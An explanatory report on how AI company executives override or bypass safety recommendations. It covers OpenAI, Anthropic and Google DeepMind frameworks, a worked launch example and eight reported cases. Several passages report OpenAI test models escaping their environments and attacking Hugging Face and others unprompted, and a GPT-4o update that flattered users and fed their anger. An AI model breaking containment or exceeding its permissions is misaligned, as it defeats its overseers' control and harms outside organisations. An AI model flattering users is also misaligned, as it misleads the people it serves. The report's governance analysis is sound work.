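# How leaders' overrides of safety decisions affect safety culture in AI companies

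## What a safety override is and who has the final say in an AI company

Companies that build the most capable AI models employ people to judge whether a model is safe enough to train further, use inside the company, or release. These staff give advice, but the chief executive usually makes the final decision. A decision to go ahead against the staff's advice is a safety override. Researchers who study organisations have long asked how overrides affect the staff whose advice was rejected, mostly by looking at spaceflight, nuclear power and aviation. In the last few years the same question has come up at AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

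Suppose a company plans to release a new AI model on Thursday. The model's safeguards should stop it from helping users break into computer networks, and the company's own rule allows them to fail in no more than 2% of attempts. Testers have tried 40 times to get this help, and the safeguards have failed twice. That is 5%, but the sample is small, and the true rate could plausibly be anything from about 0.6% to 17% (the 95% confidence interval). The head of testing asks for three more weeks to run a thousand more attempts. The chief executive must decide whether to agree, knowing that the launch date is public and a rival may release first.

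A *safety recommendation* is advice, from staff or a review body responsible for safety, that the company stop, delay or change a model, a test or a release. If they recommend delaying a launch and the chief executive goes ahead anyway, that is an *override*. The term applies whether or not the decision was right, and however the launch turns out.

He could also make a *quiet override*, which defeats the recommendation without openly rejecting it. For example, he might approve the extra tests but give the testers no extra days, or raise the 2% limit to 10%. Anyone trying to count overrides will miss many of these because they leave little written record, though the staff involved can often tell what happened.

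*Safety culture* is a term from nuclear power. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, introduced it after the 1986 Chernobyl accident and defined it in 1991. In general use, it means the lasting assumptions and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety. *Safety climate* is narrower and changes faster. It is the staff's current, shared perception of how much priority the organisation really gives to safety, and researchers usually measure it by survey. For example, if most testers believe the week after a launch that launch dates matter more than test results, that belief is part of the safety climate. It has become part of the culture if recruits pick it up five years later from people who never met the chief executive at the time.

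*Voice* means raising a concern with someone able to act on it, and *silence* means withholding a concern. The head of testing used voice. If a colleague noticed that one of the 38 attempts the safeguards stopped had nearly succeeded, but didn't mention it because the launch was so close, that would be silence. A tester who saw nothing wrong and said nothing was not silent in this sense, which is one reason silence is hard to measure from outside.

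### From test result to board at OpenAI

The large developers have written documents called safety frameworks that set out how such decisions should be made. Anthropic published the first in 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have followed. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these frameworks.

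OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's procedure, which starts with automated tests of every covered model before deployment. A Capabilities Report collects the results. If the model looks likely to cross a capability threshold, staff also prepare a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could come about, the protections against each, and the risk that remains. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It leaves smaller harms to other parts of the company's safety work.

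Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a cross-functional group of OpenAI leaders. The group can recommend deployment if it is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. It can also ask for further evaluation, as the head of testing wants in the invented case. If it finds the safeguards insufficient, it can propose stronger ones or different conditions of release. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk.

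"OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, makes the decision. Leadership approves or rejects the advisory group's advice, accepts any residual risk and decides whether to proceed. OpenAI says leadership may also decide without the group's participation, so that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The board's Safety and Security Committee sees the process and can review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. But a launch does not have to wait for the committee, so the directors' review comes after the launch unless they ask for it in time.

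Leadership also appoints the advisory group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the final decision when the group needs one. The advisers therefore need the person whose plans they assess to reappoint them. This doesn't prove that they hold back, and most corporate committees work this way, but it puts them in a weak position to disagree repeatedly. Because the chair can decide for the group, a tester's objection can also be rejected before the chief executive hears about it. If the chair finds the 40 attempts reassuring, the group recommends deployment, and the chief executive follows that recommendation without formally overriding anyone.

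OpenAI commits to documenting the relevant reports and the advisory group's decision and reasoning. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. For major deployments, OpenAI also promises to publish its reasoning for the decision. The framework does not require leadership to record that it rejected a recommendation, or why. An employee who requests the summary and then sees the model released unchanged can infer that leadership overrode the group, but may not learn why.

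It is less clear who does the testing now. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and handed fields such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. But according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had disbanded the team and said that the research leaders in these fields all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

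### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions, 3.0 to 3.4, between February and July 2026. Since version 3.0, it has relied on published roadmaps of safety goals and on Risk Reports, in which the company quantifies the risk from its deployed models. The August edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also covers the review a model goes through before Anthropic's staff may use it.

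Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive responsible for carrying out the policy. Under that version, the officer and the chief executive together made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were good enough. The governance changes that Anthropic (2026) has logged for the versions up to 3.3 deal more with who checks the company's decisions than with who makes them. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that elects members of Anthropic's board, can request an external review of a Risk Report, must approve the choice of reviewers, and receives regular briefings. None of the logged changes lets the Trust reverse a launch, though the directors it elects have a board's ordinary authority over management. The logged changes also don't require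 the company to record that leadership rejected safety advice. The Risk Reports do record what the company believed about a risk at the time, which can help someone reconstruct a decision later.

How much an executive can override depends partly on how much the rules leave open. According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. In version 3.1, Anthropic described pausing as something it is free to do whenever it sees fit, even where the policy does not require it. When a binding rule requires a pause, the chief executive has to break it to go ahead, but when pausing is optional, the safety team has to persuade him to do it.

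Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) requires a safety case for any model that reaches a critical capability level, and a corporate governance body must approve that case before general release, according to ConductAtlas, a site that summarises company policies. A safety case is an argument, open to assessment, that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. Google (2026) names the Launch Review forum as the body that approves Google DeepMind's model releases.

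Several councils advise Google DeepMind. The company's *Responsibility & Safety* describes a Responsibility and Safety Council, chaired by chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and vice-president Helen King, which assesses projects against the company's AI principles. Co-founder Shane Legg leads an AGI Safety Council, and senior Google managers and directors of the parent company, Alphabet, sit on an AGI Futures Council. Alphabet's management and board could stop or reverse a launch, as they could at any subsidiary. An approved safety case is documented, but the document would not by itself show whether anyone on the forum disagreed. An independent commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new governance section thin and notes that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

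An OpenAI chief executive who launches against the advisory group's recommendation is using a power that the company's framework grants him. At Google DeepMind, a general release without an approved safety case would breach the framework, so an override would probably take a different form. Anyone in a hurry to release has a reason to try to influence the approvers before they decide, and outsiders would have little chance of seeing it.

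### Rules rewritten since August 2026

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company explained that its models were approaching or reaching critical thresholds that were largely theoretical when it drafted most of the framework in 2023. A month earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that models under test had escaped their closed environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

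OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 framework that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. The framework's guideline for models with Critical cyber capability was to halt further development until the company had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached that level, and for the definition it linked to its announcement of the April 2025 framework. OpenAI then had to satisfy a rule that it had written and could revise.

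OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes the newer procedure. A model now needs a safety review before employees can use it outside research, and another before it goes to the public. OpenAI also asks for safety cases and for stronger evidence of good behaviour during training. The post is less definite than the 2025 framework about who decides. The framework requires the Safety Advisory Group to assess every covered deployment, while the post says that OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the board committee. This may be only careless drafting in a blog post, which does not set the rules. A tester would still need the full text of the procedure to know whether the group must see her results before a launch. The separate governance framework that OpenAI (2026) published in May to meet Californian and European law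 keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

Anthropic has been revising too. In a roadmap of 19 October, it promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026). Its statements in November show how much judgement goes into deciding whether a threshold has been met. In a stock-exchange filing of 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written in the technical report on its newest model that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true. A company can therefore reach opposite answers about whether it has met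 a threshold by choosing to assess either its current model or the trend.

Google DeepMind had published no later rewrite by the end of July 2026, when its list of versions ended with 3.1.

### Six ways to launch on Thursday

The chief executive in the hypothetical case could keep to his planned date in several ways, only one of which involves telling the head of testing that he disagrees.

In an *open rejection*, he writes to her that he has read the report, thinks two failures in 40 are too few to justify a three-week delay, and takes responsibility for going ahead. She loses the argument, but she knows who made the decision and why, and everyone else will know too if the failures turn out to be real.

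With *compressed testing*, he agrees that more tests are a good idea but keeps the launch date. The team has three days, so it makes about 140 attempts instead of a thousand and drops the most elaborate attacks, which take longest to set up. The launch document lists the additional testing as done, which is accurate but incomplete.

A *skipped review* happens when someone in the product group classifies a model as a minor update to the previous one, and minor updates do not go to the review body. Frameworks need some such boundary, or every small fix would require a committee. OpenAI's framework covers incremental updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability. OpenAI leaves ambiguous cases to the Safety Advisory Group, but this helps only if someone tells the group that a case is ambiguous.

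He can also grant the whole three weeks and then *withhold the resources*. The computing cluster that the testers need is busy with launch preparations, and the two engineers who know the test software are on another project. After three weeks there are no new results and no remaining reason to delay the release. This form of override is the hardest to prove, because every company is short of computing power and a refusal may be sincere. Under OpenAI's framework, leadership makes the final decision and is also responsible for resourcing the safety work, so the same person makes the decision and controls much of the evidence for it.

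A *changed threshold* lets the model pass without any new evidence, as when the company in the invented example raises the permitted failure rate from 2% to 10%. Thresholds do need revising, and a change can be proper. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, gave a reason and logged the change. OpenAI has a rule for lowering its safeguards when a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protections. It must first satisfy itself that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change in public, and stay more protective than the rival. The change in the invented example is an override because a recommendation was pending under the old limit and the new limit made it moot.

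The last case is the *reversed burden of proof*, in which the chief executive asks the head of testing to show that the model is unsafe. She cannot, because the interval around her result runs from 0.6% to 17% and so includes rates below the 2% limit. The product group could not have shown that the model was safe either, since the interval also includes rates far above the limit. Whether the model ships after these 40 attempts therefore depends on who has to prove what. A thousand attempts could settle the question. If the rate stayed at 5%, the interval would shrink to roughly 4% to 6.5%, clearly over the limit. On paper, OpenAI's framework places the burden on those who want to launch, because the advisory group recommends deployment when it is confident in the safeguards. A leader who asks "can you prove there is a problem?" shifts that burden without changing the rules.

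These forms usually overlap in [actual cases at AI companies](#). A team short of computing power also has to compress its tests, and it will find any burden of proof harder to meet.

### Why the final say usually stays with executives

An override is not in itself a fault. The people who run tests will be wrong fairly often when samples are small and the systems are of a new kind. In February 2026 Anthropic conceded that ruling out one of its own thresholds required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Companies with similar worries also reach different conclusions. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* contrasts OpenAI's decision in August 2026 to pause some work on its models over safety concerns with Anthropic's argument, days earlier, that its safeguards, if followed, made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. At least one of the companies may have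 misjudged its own situation, but it is not obvious which.

Delay also has drawbacks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks in late 2026, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies. Precautions short of delay also use resources. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Precautions can also reduce safety, for instance when a less careful rival takes the lead or when a delayed release contains a fix that users need.

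The trade-off fits in one line. Delay is worth it when

*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the safeguards really are inadequate, *r* the share of the resulting harm that the extra weeks would prevent, *H* the size of that harm and *C* the cost of waiting. Say the harm would be $2 billion, the extra weeks would prevent half of it, and waiting costs $60 million. If the head of testing puts *p* at 10%, the left side comes to $100 million and she is right to ask for time. If the chief executive puts it at 5%, the left side is $50 million and he is right to launch. Two failures in 40 cannot tell them which figure is better. Both are being reasonable, and someone still has to choose.

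Whoever has the final say should arguably be able to see both sides of the inequality. Testers know most about *p* and *r* but rarely know *C*, and a body that is accountable for accidents but not for delays has a strong incentive to ask for more time. Safety recommendations can also conflict. For example, a security team may want to release a patched model today while the testers want to hold it. A single decision-maker can settle such conflicts and be held accountable for the result, which is presumably why OpenAI denied its advisory group the power to block a decision by failing to make one.

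The company bears most of *C*, while other people bear most of *H*. Even a well-meaning executive will undercount the harm if he counts costs as his shareholders do. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, has argued that labs should take "enough time" to reach a reasonable standard of safety, whether they choose to or somebody compels them. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that the robustness of such efforts will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment internally. Amodei himself has proposed that regulators should be able to block releases, and even internal training, where they judge the risk unacceptable. Someone has to make the final decision, but whether that person should always work for the company remains an open question.

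The argument for executive authority also supports open rejection far better than the quiet forms of override, because it assumes that one well-informed person weighs everything and answers for the choice. Compressed tests and missing computing power leave the executive less informed, and a skipped review or a convenient new threshold leaves nobody clearly answerable. The inequality also omits a harm that arises under every form of override. The head of testing will have another doubtful result next quarter, and she will remember what happened to this one when she decides whether to report it.

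## Safety recommendations that AI executives overruled or bypassed

Outsiders learn of only a few overrides at AI companies, mainly through leaks and lawsuits, so the eight cases below are a biased sample. Six involve OpenAI, which has an unusual number of outspoken former employees and has been sued by its co-founder Elon Musk, so the count doesn't show that other companies override their safety staff less often. The sample probably also omits many decisions in which an executive rejected a warning and nothing went wrong, since people had little reason to leak them.

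In some cases, staff advised against a release and a leader went ahead, which is an override in the strict sense. In others, nobody asked for a stop, but staff complained that they lacked the time or computing power to do their work.

### Google's Bard and the edited risk evaluation

Google announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 but held it back as too risky, three people told the New York Times for a story that Communications Today reprinted as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Google's leaders became less cautious after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told a council of research and safety executives that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was pushing hard to release Google's AI. Jen Gennai, who ran the group that reviewed products against Google's AI principles, attended the meeting and summed up his message for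 her staff as "This is the company priority", in a recording that the Times reviewed. She added that some of the executives had said they would maintain their safety standards.

*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation carried in Insurance Journal, drew on accounts from 18 current and former workers and on internal documents. Google scored its products on several measures of readiness for release. In December 2022, Gennai told her group that child safety would still need 100%, but that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for a launch on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. When Google asked employees to try Bard, its new chatbot, one found that its instructions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash. In February 2023, another wrote in a note to an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch".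 Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

In March two of Gennai's reviewers submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking Bard's release because they believed Bard was not ready, even with its safeguards. Two people familiar with the process told the Times that Gennai then removed the recommendation from the document and played down the severity of the risks. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

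Gennai disputes that account. She told the Times that Bard was an experiment, so the reviewers were not supposed to say whether to proceed, and that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms". She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone, and that she had sent the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. In Business Insider's *Two Google employees tried to stop the company from launching Bard* (2023), a Google representative said that people widely recognised how cautious the release had been.

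Both sides agree that the reviewers wrote an evaluation, Gennai changed it, and senior leaders then approved the launch. They dispute whether her changes made Bard look safer, and only a comparison of the two versions could settle that. If the anonymous sources are right, the document reached senior leaders without the reviewers' advice, so those leaders may not have known that they were overriding anyone. If Gennai is right, the reviewers had already lost their say in whether to launch because Bard was called an "experiment".

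The reviewers could find out what had happened to their text. Most of the staff saw only the launch, though thousands of them had read a colleague's plea against launching Bard a month earlier. Some people at Google thought the company had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Ethics staff told Bloomberg that speaking up had become futile. Both news reports came out within about a month of the launch, too early to tell whether the reviewers had been right about the harm.

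### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose procedures dated from 2021. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and that a model that crossed one would need a review before its first release or before being added to another product.

In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India before the board had reviewed it. OpenAI had advised against the test, according to the news outlet Madhyamam's summary of a New Yorker investigation. Tasha McCauley, then a director of OpenAI, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it. The researcher Jacob Hilton said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

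Madhyamam also reports that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about the test at the time, in which case Altman could hardly have told his directors about it. But if OpenAI advised against the test, somebody there knew that Microsoft was considering it. The advice may have come from staff below the leadership, or the leaders may have learned of the test between the launch and the board meeting. Without knowing which, it is hard to say whether Altman withheld anything.

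Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw first told the New York Times that the trials in India had not involved GPT-4, but Microsoft later confirmed that they had. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified about the test in Musk's lawsuit. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she told the court that the model did not present a huge risk, but objected that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". OpenAI's lawyers got her to concede that, in her "speculative opinion", the company's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company.

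Campbell's point matters even when the model is fairly harmless. A company that skips the review of such a model loses little information about it, but shows everyone involved that a product team can bypass the board and still launch. Five current and former Microsoft employees told the Times in 2023 that the company did not consistently enforce or follow its own responsible-AI guidelines. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, replied that the company's commitment "remains steadfast".

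### A fifth of the computing power for Superalignment

In July 2023, OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. It publicly promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ten months later, the company dissolved the team, which by then had about 25 people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it had never received anything close to that share.

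OpenAI allocated its computing power every quarter, and researchers could request extra, called "flex" compute, between allocations. Kahn's sources said that leaders routinely refused the team's requests for it. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

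The promise was vague enough to make a breach hard to prove. One source said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the rest in the fourth. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and had promised the team 20 of them in equal portions over 48 months. After ten months, the team should have received about 4 units, so it could have been on schedule with far less than 20. If OpenAI had meant to provide most of the 20 at the end, the team could have been on schedule with only 1. The repeated refusals are therefore better evidence than the missing 20%, because they show that leaders turned down specific requests from a team whose share was already small.

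Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly after resigning in May 2024 that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly thanked him and wrote that the company had to keep raising the level of its safety work to match the stakes. Most of Kahn's sources said the compute shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman, staff revolted and Altman returned. They thought the team had lost Sutskever, the only person with enough influence to argue for its budget. One source disagreed and said the problem had existed from the start.

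This case resembles a quiet override in which a leader withholds resources. It falls outside this report's definition of an override because Kahn's sources do not describe the team as recommending that OpenAI stop or delay a model. The team published some research, including experiments where a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of resources held back its more ambitious ideas. Team members could compare each refusal with a public promise, but to anyone outside the team it would have looked like an ordinary budget decision.

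### One week to test GPT-4o

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to use its new procedure for assessing catastrophic risks. The company invited employees to a party for the product before the tests began, and the testers had one week. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post (republished in the Sun Journal) that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

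A representative of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, also speaking anonymously, gave the Post a different account. He agreed that the schedule had been "squeezed" but said that a week was enough to complete the tests. The team had rehearsed and had human evaluators in several cities ready to start when the model arrived, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April, he had also agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

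The fallback plan is the best argument for OpenAI. Executives are more likely to act on a bad test result in the last week before a launch if they have a tested substitute ready than if their only alternative is to cancel. But the plan could only help with dangers that the testers found in their one week and that the Safety Advisory Group then had time to understand. The team had already warned the group that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

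Nobody in the Post's account advised OpenAI to hold back GPT-4o. The employees who complained expected the model to pass, but they were bothered that the company had treated the testing procedure as an afterthought. The evidence that the schedule was compressed is strong, because the company's critics and its own test team describe it in much the same way. There is no comparable evidence that the testers missed a danger.

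OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn’t cut corners on our safety process" but recognised that the launch had been stressful. She also said the company had held back some multimedia features for further safety work and had committed to allowing more time in future. The test team's representative said, "After that, we said, 'Let's not do it again.'" That resolution may not have lasted, as City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* later reported that some researchers inside the company believed it no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons.

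### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI explained how it made one of these decisions in a May 2025 post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. On 25 April 2025, it had released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

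OpenAI's update did well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers, who talk to a model before launch to judge how it behaves, reported that the updated model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test that measured it. The company chose to launch the update despite the testers' impression, and later called this "the wrong call".

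According to OpenAI, the testers voiced unease but did not recommend a stop. That makes this a borderline case under the definition, but cases like it may be common. Experienced testers can notice that something is wrong before they can say what it is, and their impressions carry no weight if decisions are based only on measured results. The trial made this problem worse because people often enjoy flattery, so the fault itself could produce good ratings.

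OpenAI did not name the person who made the decision, but it promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative. On the central point, OpenAI's account is about as reliable as a company's account of itself can be, since a company has little reason to invent its own mistake. The details are less reliable because OpenAI chose which ones to publish, and no tester has confirmed how strongly the warning was worded.

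### Meta's chatbots and minors

New Mexico's attorney general is suing Meta over harm to children on its platforms and obtained internal emails and messages through the court. In a filing reported by Reuters in January 2026, the state alleges that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected safety staff's recommendations and let minors use AI companions that the staff had warned were capable of sexual conversation.

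The messages date from early 2024. Safety staff objected to chatbots built for romantic roleplay and were especially worried about romantic scenarios involving users under 18. In March, one employee wrote that the staff had pushed hard for a control to let parents turn the chatbots off, but that the leaders of the AI product group had refused and said it was Zuckerberg's decision.

In that sentence, an employee reports what the product leaders said Zuckerberg had decided, and the filing included no messages written by Zuckerberg himself. Other messages suggest that he did want limits, such as a block on explicit conversations with younger teenagers. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents" to give an inaccurate picture. The state had a strong incentive to choose the most damaging documents, though it could not make them up.

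The filing is therefore better evidence of what the safety staff believed than of what the chief executive said. They asked for restrictions, did not get all of them, and understood that the refusal came from senior leadership. Shortly before the filing became public, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version with parental controls. This was close to what the staff had requested almost two years earlier, but by then the company was also facing a trial.

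### Advisers against ChatGPT's adult mode

OpenAI's safety employees wrote a ban on erotic content into the company's rules in late 2021, and the company largely followed their cautious advice for about four years. In 2024, some employees and executives proposed a range of pornographic products. Others objected that the company was already struggling to protect its users' mental health, and the idea faded.

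In October 2025 Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversation for adults. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, he gave his employees no warning, and OpenAI had introduced a council of outside advisers on well-being only hours before. The council's members, who include specialists in psychology and cognitive neuroscience, had strong reservations, but OpenAI told them that it was going ahead.

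A Wall Street Journal story, reprinted as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, gives the fullest account of what followed. When the council met with the company in January 2026, its members were unanimous and angry. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find a way to access the X-rated chats. OpenAI's system for estimating a user's age had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. Roughly 100 million people under 18 use ChatGPT each week, so at that rate the system would misclassify about 12 million of them. An OpenAI spokeswoman said that the system performed about as well as others in the industry and would never be completely foolproof.

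OpenAI officials also argued from principle, saying that they were not comfortable banning sexual content for adults. Some staff compared the ban to older restrictions on LGBT topics. Altman had suggested that explicit content would probably increase growth and revenue.

In early March OpenAI postponed the launch, saying it was prioritizing other products, though it still planned to release the feature eventually. Later that month it put the project on hold indefinitely and said it would first study the long-term effects of such conversations. Business Today's *OpenAI shelves erotic chatbot plans indefinitely amid safety fears, investor pushback* reported that a spokesperson had confirmed the hold. In September Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date.

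The advisers got the outcome they wanted, but it is hard to tell how much they influenced it. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that investors saw little profit for the risk. Employees doubted that the project fitted OpenAI's mission, the training data were difficult to clean, and the company was turning towards productivity tools. A council member could not tell from this case whether objecting works, because OpenAI went ahead after the council objected and stopped after several other things had also gone wrong.

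### The emails before the Hugging Face attack

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The New York Times, which saw messages from the exchange, reported this on 29 September, and DT Next reprinted the story as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

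The employees said that OpenAI then added no security protocols. They also said that workers had raised concerns about testing for months, and that the company had dismissed these concerns or acted too slowly. The models later broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations, although nobody had instructed them to.

The story does not name the executives who replied. Employees told the Times that Brockman and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many day-to-day security decisions and that Altman was not closely involved. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company took every security concern seriously, had internal channels for reporting concerns and recognised "a need to move faster". The Times disclosed in the story that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

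Nobody disputes that the attack happened. The evidence that employees gave a warning is strong, because reporters saw the messages. There is also good evidence that executives put the schedule first, although the full exchange is not public. Only the employees' word supports the claim that nothing changed afterwards.

It is unclear whether the safeguards the employees wanted would have prevented the attack. Monitoring can mean a system that halts a test as soon as a model does something forbidden, which might have stopped the agents inside the test environment. It can also mean logs that a person reads the next morning, which might only have shortened the attack or helped to explain it. The Times did not specify in its story which kind the employees had in mind, or whether their emails concerned the same tests the models later escaped from.

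In September, OpenAI disclosed that new safeguards had failed to stop its latest model from reaching the internet, which suggests that extra protection in the spring might have failed too. But when the company reviewed its records, it also found other cases of unauthorised access that it had missed, the kind that better monitoring is meant to catch.

In the inequality for deciding whether to delay, the employees were warning about *p*, the chance that the safeguards were inadequate. The attack showed that they were inadequate, but it did not show how large *r* was, the share of the harm that the requested measures would have prevented. Hindsight is also a problem, because a company that tests many models will receive many warnings, and a reporter looking back after a disaster will find the ones that seem to have predicted it.

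The executives' decision was still an override, whether or not more monitoring would have helped. Before the story appeared, perhaps only the two employees, the executives and some colleagues knew about the emails. Now everyone at OpenAI can read that there was a warning, then a refusal, then an attack. Many will probably conclude that the refusal caused the attack, even though the evidence doesn't establish that.

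Outsiders who reported flaws to OpenAI had similar experiences. In July the security company Hacktron showed OpenAI a way into its systems, and Stuckey replied that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

### The eight cases compared

The last column rates the evidence for the decision itself, not for any harm that followed.

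| Case | Who advised what | Who decided | Visibility inside the company | What followed | Company's reply | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard, 2023 | Two reviewers: block the release | A group of senior leaders, after Gennai edited the evaluation | Launch visible to all; the edit known to few | Limited launch; ethics staff called speaking up futile | Gennai says she corrected errors and added risks | Good for the edit and the launch; disputed on whether the edit hid risks |
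| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | OpenAI reportedly advised against it; the joint board had not reviewed it | Microsoft | Low; one OpenAI director heard informally | Little reaction at OpenAI, according to Hilton | Microsoft denied it, then confirmed it | Strong for the test; weak on who knew and when |
| Superalignment's computing power, 2023–24 | The team asked for more capacity | OpenAI research and technology leaders | Clear to the team | Less ambitious research; OpenAI dissolved the team | No response on the missing compute | Good for the refusals; unclear whether OpenAI broke the promise |
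| GPT-4o tests, 2024 | Staff complained about the lack of time | OpenAI's leaders set the launch date | High among testers | Launch on schedule; promise of more time in future | No corners cut, but a stressful launch | Strong for the one-week schedule; none for a missed danger |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Expert testers felt that something was off | OpenAI, no individual named | Known to testers and launch staff | OpenAI began to withdraw the update after three days | Called the launch the wrong call | Strong: the company's own admission |
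| Meta's chatbots, 2024 | Safety staff: restrict romantic chatbots and add parental controls | Zuckerberg, according to staff messages | Discussed among safety and product staff | Meta suspended teenagers' access in 2026 | Accuses the state of selecting documents | Good for the staff's advice; second-hand on Zuckerberg |
| ChatGPT's adult mode, 2025–26 | Well-being council: unanimously opposed | Altman announced it; OpenAI later put it on hold | High; the announcement surprised staff | No launch by September 2026 | Wants long-term research first | Good for the opposition; unclear what changed the decision |
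| Monitoring during tests, 2026 | Two employees: the company is not monitoring its models properly | Unnamed OpenAI executives | Low until the press report | Models later attacked Hugging Face and others | Takes all concerns seriously; is strengthening security | Strong for the warning, good for the refusal; none that the safeguards would have prevented the attack |

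## How staff learn which priority is real

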